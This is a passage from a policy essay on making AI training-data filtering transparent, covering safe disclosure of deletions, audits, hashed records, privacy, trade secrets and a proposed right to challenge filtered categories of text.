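Publishing everything a filter removed could do harm. A list of deleted papers on pathogens, for example, would help someone who wants to build a weapon find useful research. For such material, the developer could give the full list to vetted auditors and publish only the number of deletions, readable descriptions of what was deleted, the auditors' estimate of how many deletions were mistakes, and the obvious mistakes themselves. O'Brien and colleagues safely described some of their filter's mistakes, including a deleted basketball article.

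Openness might also help people get around a filter. If website owners knew the exact judge prompt and threshold, some could rewrite propaganda until it scored just below the cutoff. This concern is reasonable for web data that a company has yet to collect, but it matters much less for preference data like OLMo 2's, which the developer produces itself and can freeze before publishing anything.

The developer may have more reason to game the process. If it knows every test prompt in advance, it can train the model to do well on those prompts without changing the model's behavior elsewhere. An auditor should hold back some prompts until retraining is over.

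Delayed release would also help against gaming, as long as the company can't change the record before releasing it. Before retraining, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the judge prompt, the targets and the list of deletions. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the code. When the company releases the record a few months later, anyone can check that it matches the published hash.

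Privacy is a stronger reason to hold back individual documents. A filter may have removed someone's home address, medical history or account of abuse, and publishing a sample would spread the information the deletion was meant to protect. Reviewers can read these documents under confidentiality rules. Developers can calculate removal rates by the dialect of a text or the groups it mentions, without trying to identify its author. This shows less accurately whose writing is removed, but it avoids compiling a database of writers' race, disability or sexuality.

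### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Data processing is expensive, so a company may not want to reveal its methods. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for data processing. A competitor could save money by copying a good attribution method or an efficient way of cleaning web pages. But a company can publish the record without publishing its code. If it disclosed that it counts pity toward disabled people as a harm, disabled people would learn something they need to know, and competitors would gain little.

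A sample of deleted examples is more sensitive because it shows what the company had copied. Wan and colleagues argue that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from revealing their training data. A publisher suing a developer could use a deleted chapter as evidence, even if no model trained on it. That risk explains the secrecy, but it doesn't justify hiding the sample from everyone, because a regulator could receive it confidentially.

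Auditors would need much better access than they have now. Judging by the index scores, at most two of the 13 companies, IBM and possibly Writer, got credit for giving a third party direct access to their training data. An auditor whom the company selects and pays has a reason to be lenient, so a regulator or an independent body could choose the auditor and charge the company. Whoever chooses the auditor, it should publish its methods and error estimates, because otherwise the public would have to trust the auditor instead of the company.

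### A right to challenge a category

Critics of transparency can accept all of these arrangements and still say that a record gives nobody the power to change anything. The index offers some support for this view, since after three rounds of public scoring the average was only four points higher in 2025 than in 2023. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored more than twice as high on average as those that serve both businesses and consumers, although Amazon, with 39 points, is an exception. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk of the models they buy. The pattern suggests that disclosure improves when the people asking for it can buy from another company, but someone whose dialect a filter removes usually has no such leverage.

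A right to challenge how the filter treats a category of text would let outsiders contest its decisions. Before retraining, the developer would publish its filtering record and wait a few weeks. Anyone could then argue that the filter treats a category wrongly and submit removed examples as evidence. Independent reviewers, including people from the affected group, would read a random sample from the category, so that an organized campaign couldn't win by collecting the few examples that suit it.

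The reviewers would also need a standard for deciding a challenge, and they could use the developer's own ratio for weighing the two mistakes. Suppose the developer has said that keeping a harmful example is four times as bad as losing a harmless one. By that ratio, removing a category makes sense only if at least 20% of it is harmful. If the reviewers judge that only 5% is, the developer would have to restore the category or explain publicly why the ratio doesn't apply. Critics could challenge the ratio too, but a panel or a legislature should settle that dispute, because reading more examples won't show how bad each mistake is.

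This standard works best for filters that judge each text separately. Reviewers can't tell from reading a group of examples how they will affect a model together. For a filter based on model behavior, the developer should therefore have to show that removing the category changes the model more than removing the same number of examples at random. If it doesn't, the developer has little reason to delete the category.

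Challenges are easiest to act on during fine-tuning, because the list of deletions exists before the new training run begins. After pretraining, a successful challenge could require the developer to train the whole model again, so people need to see the list before pretraining starts. In urgent cases, such as a model recommending overdoses, the developer should remove the examples at once, hear challenges afterwards, and restore any wrongly deleted text the next time it trains.
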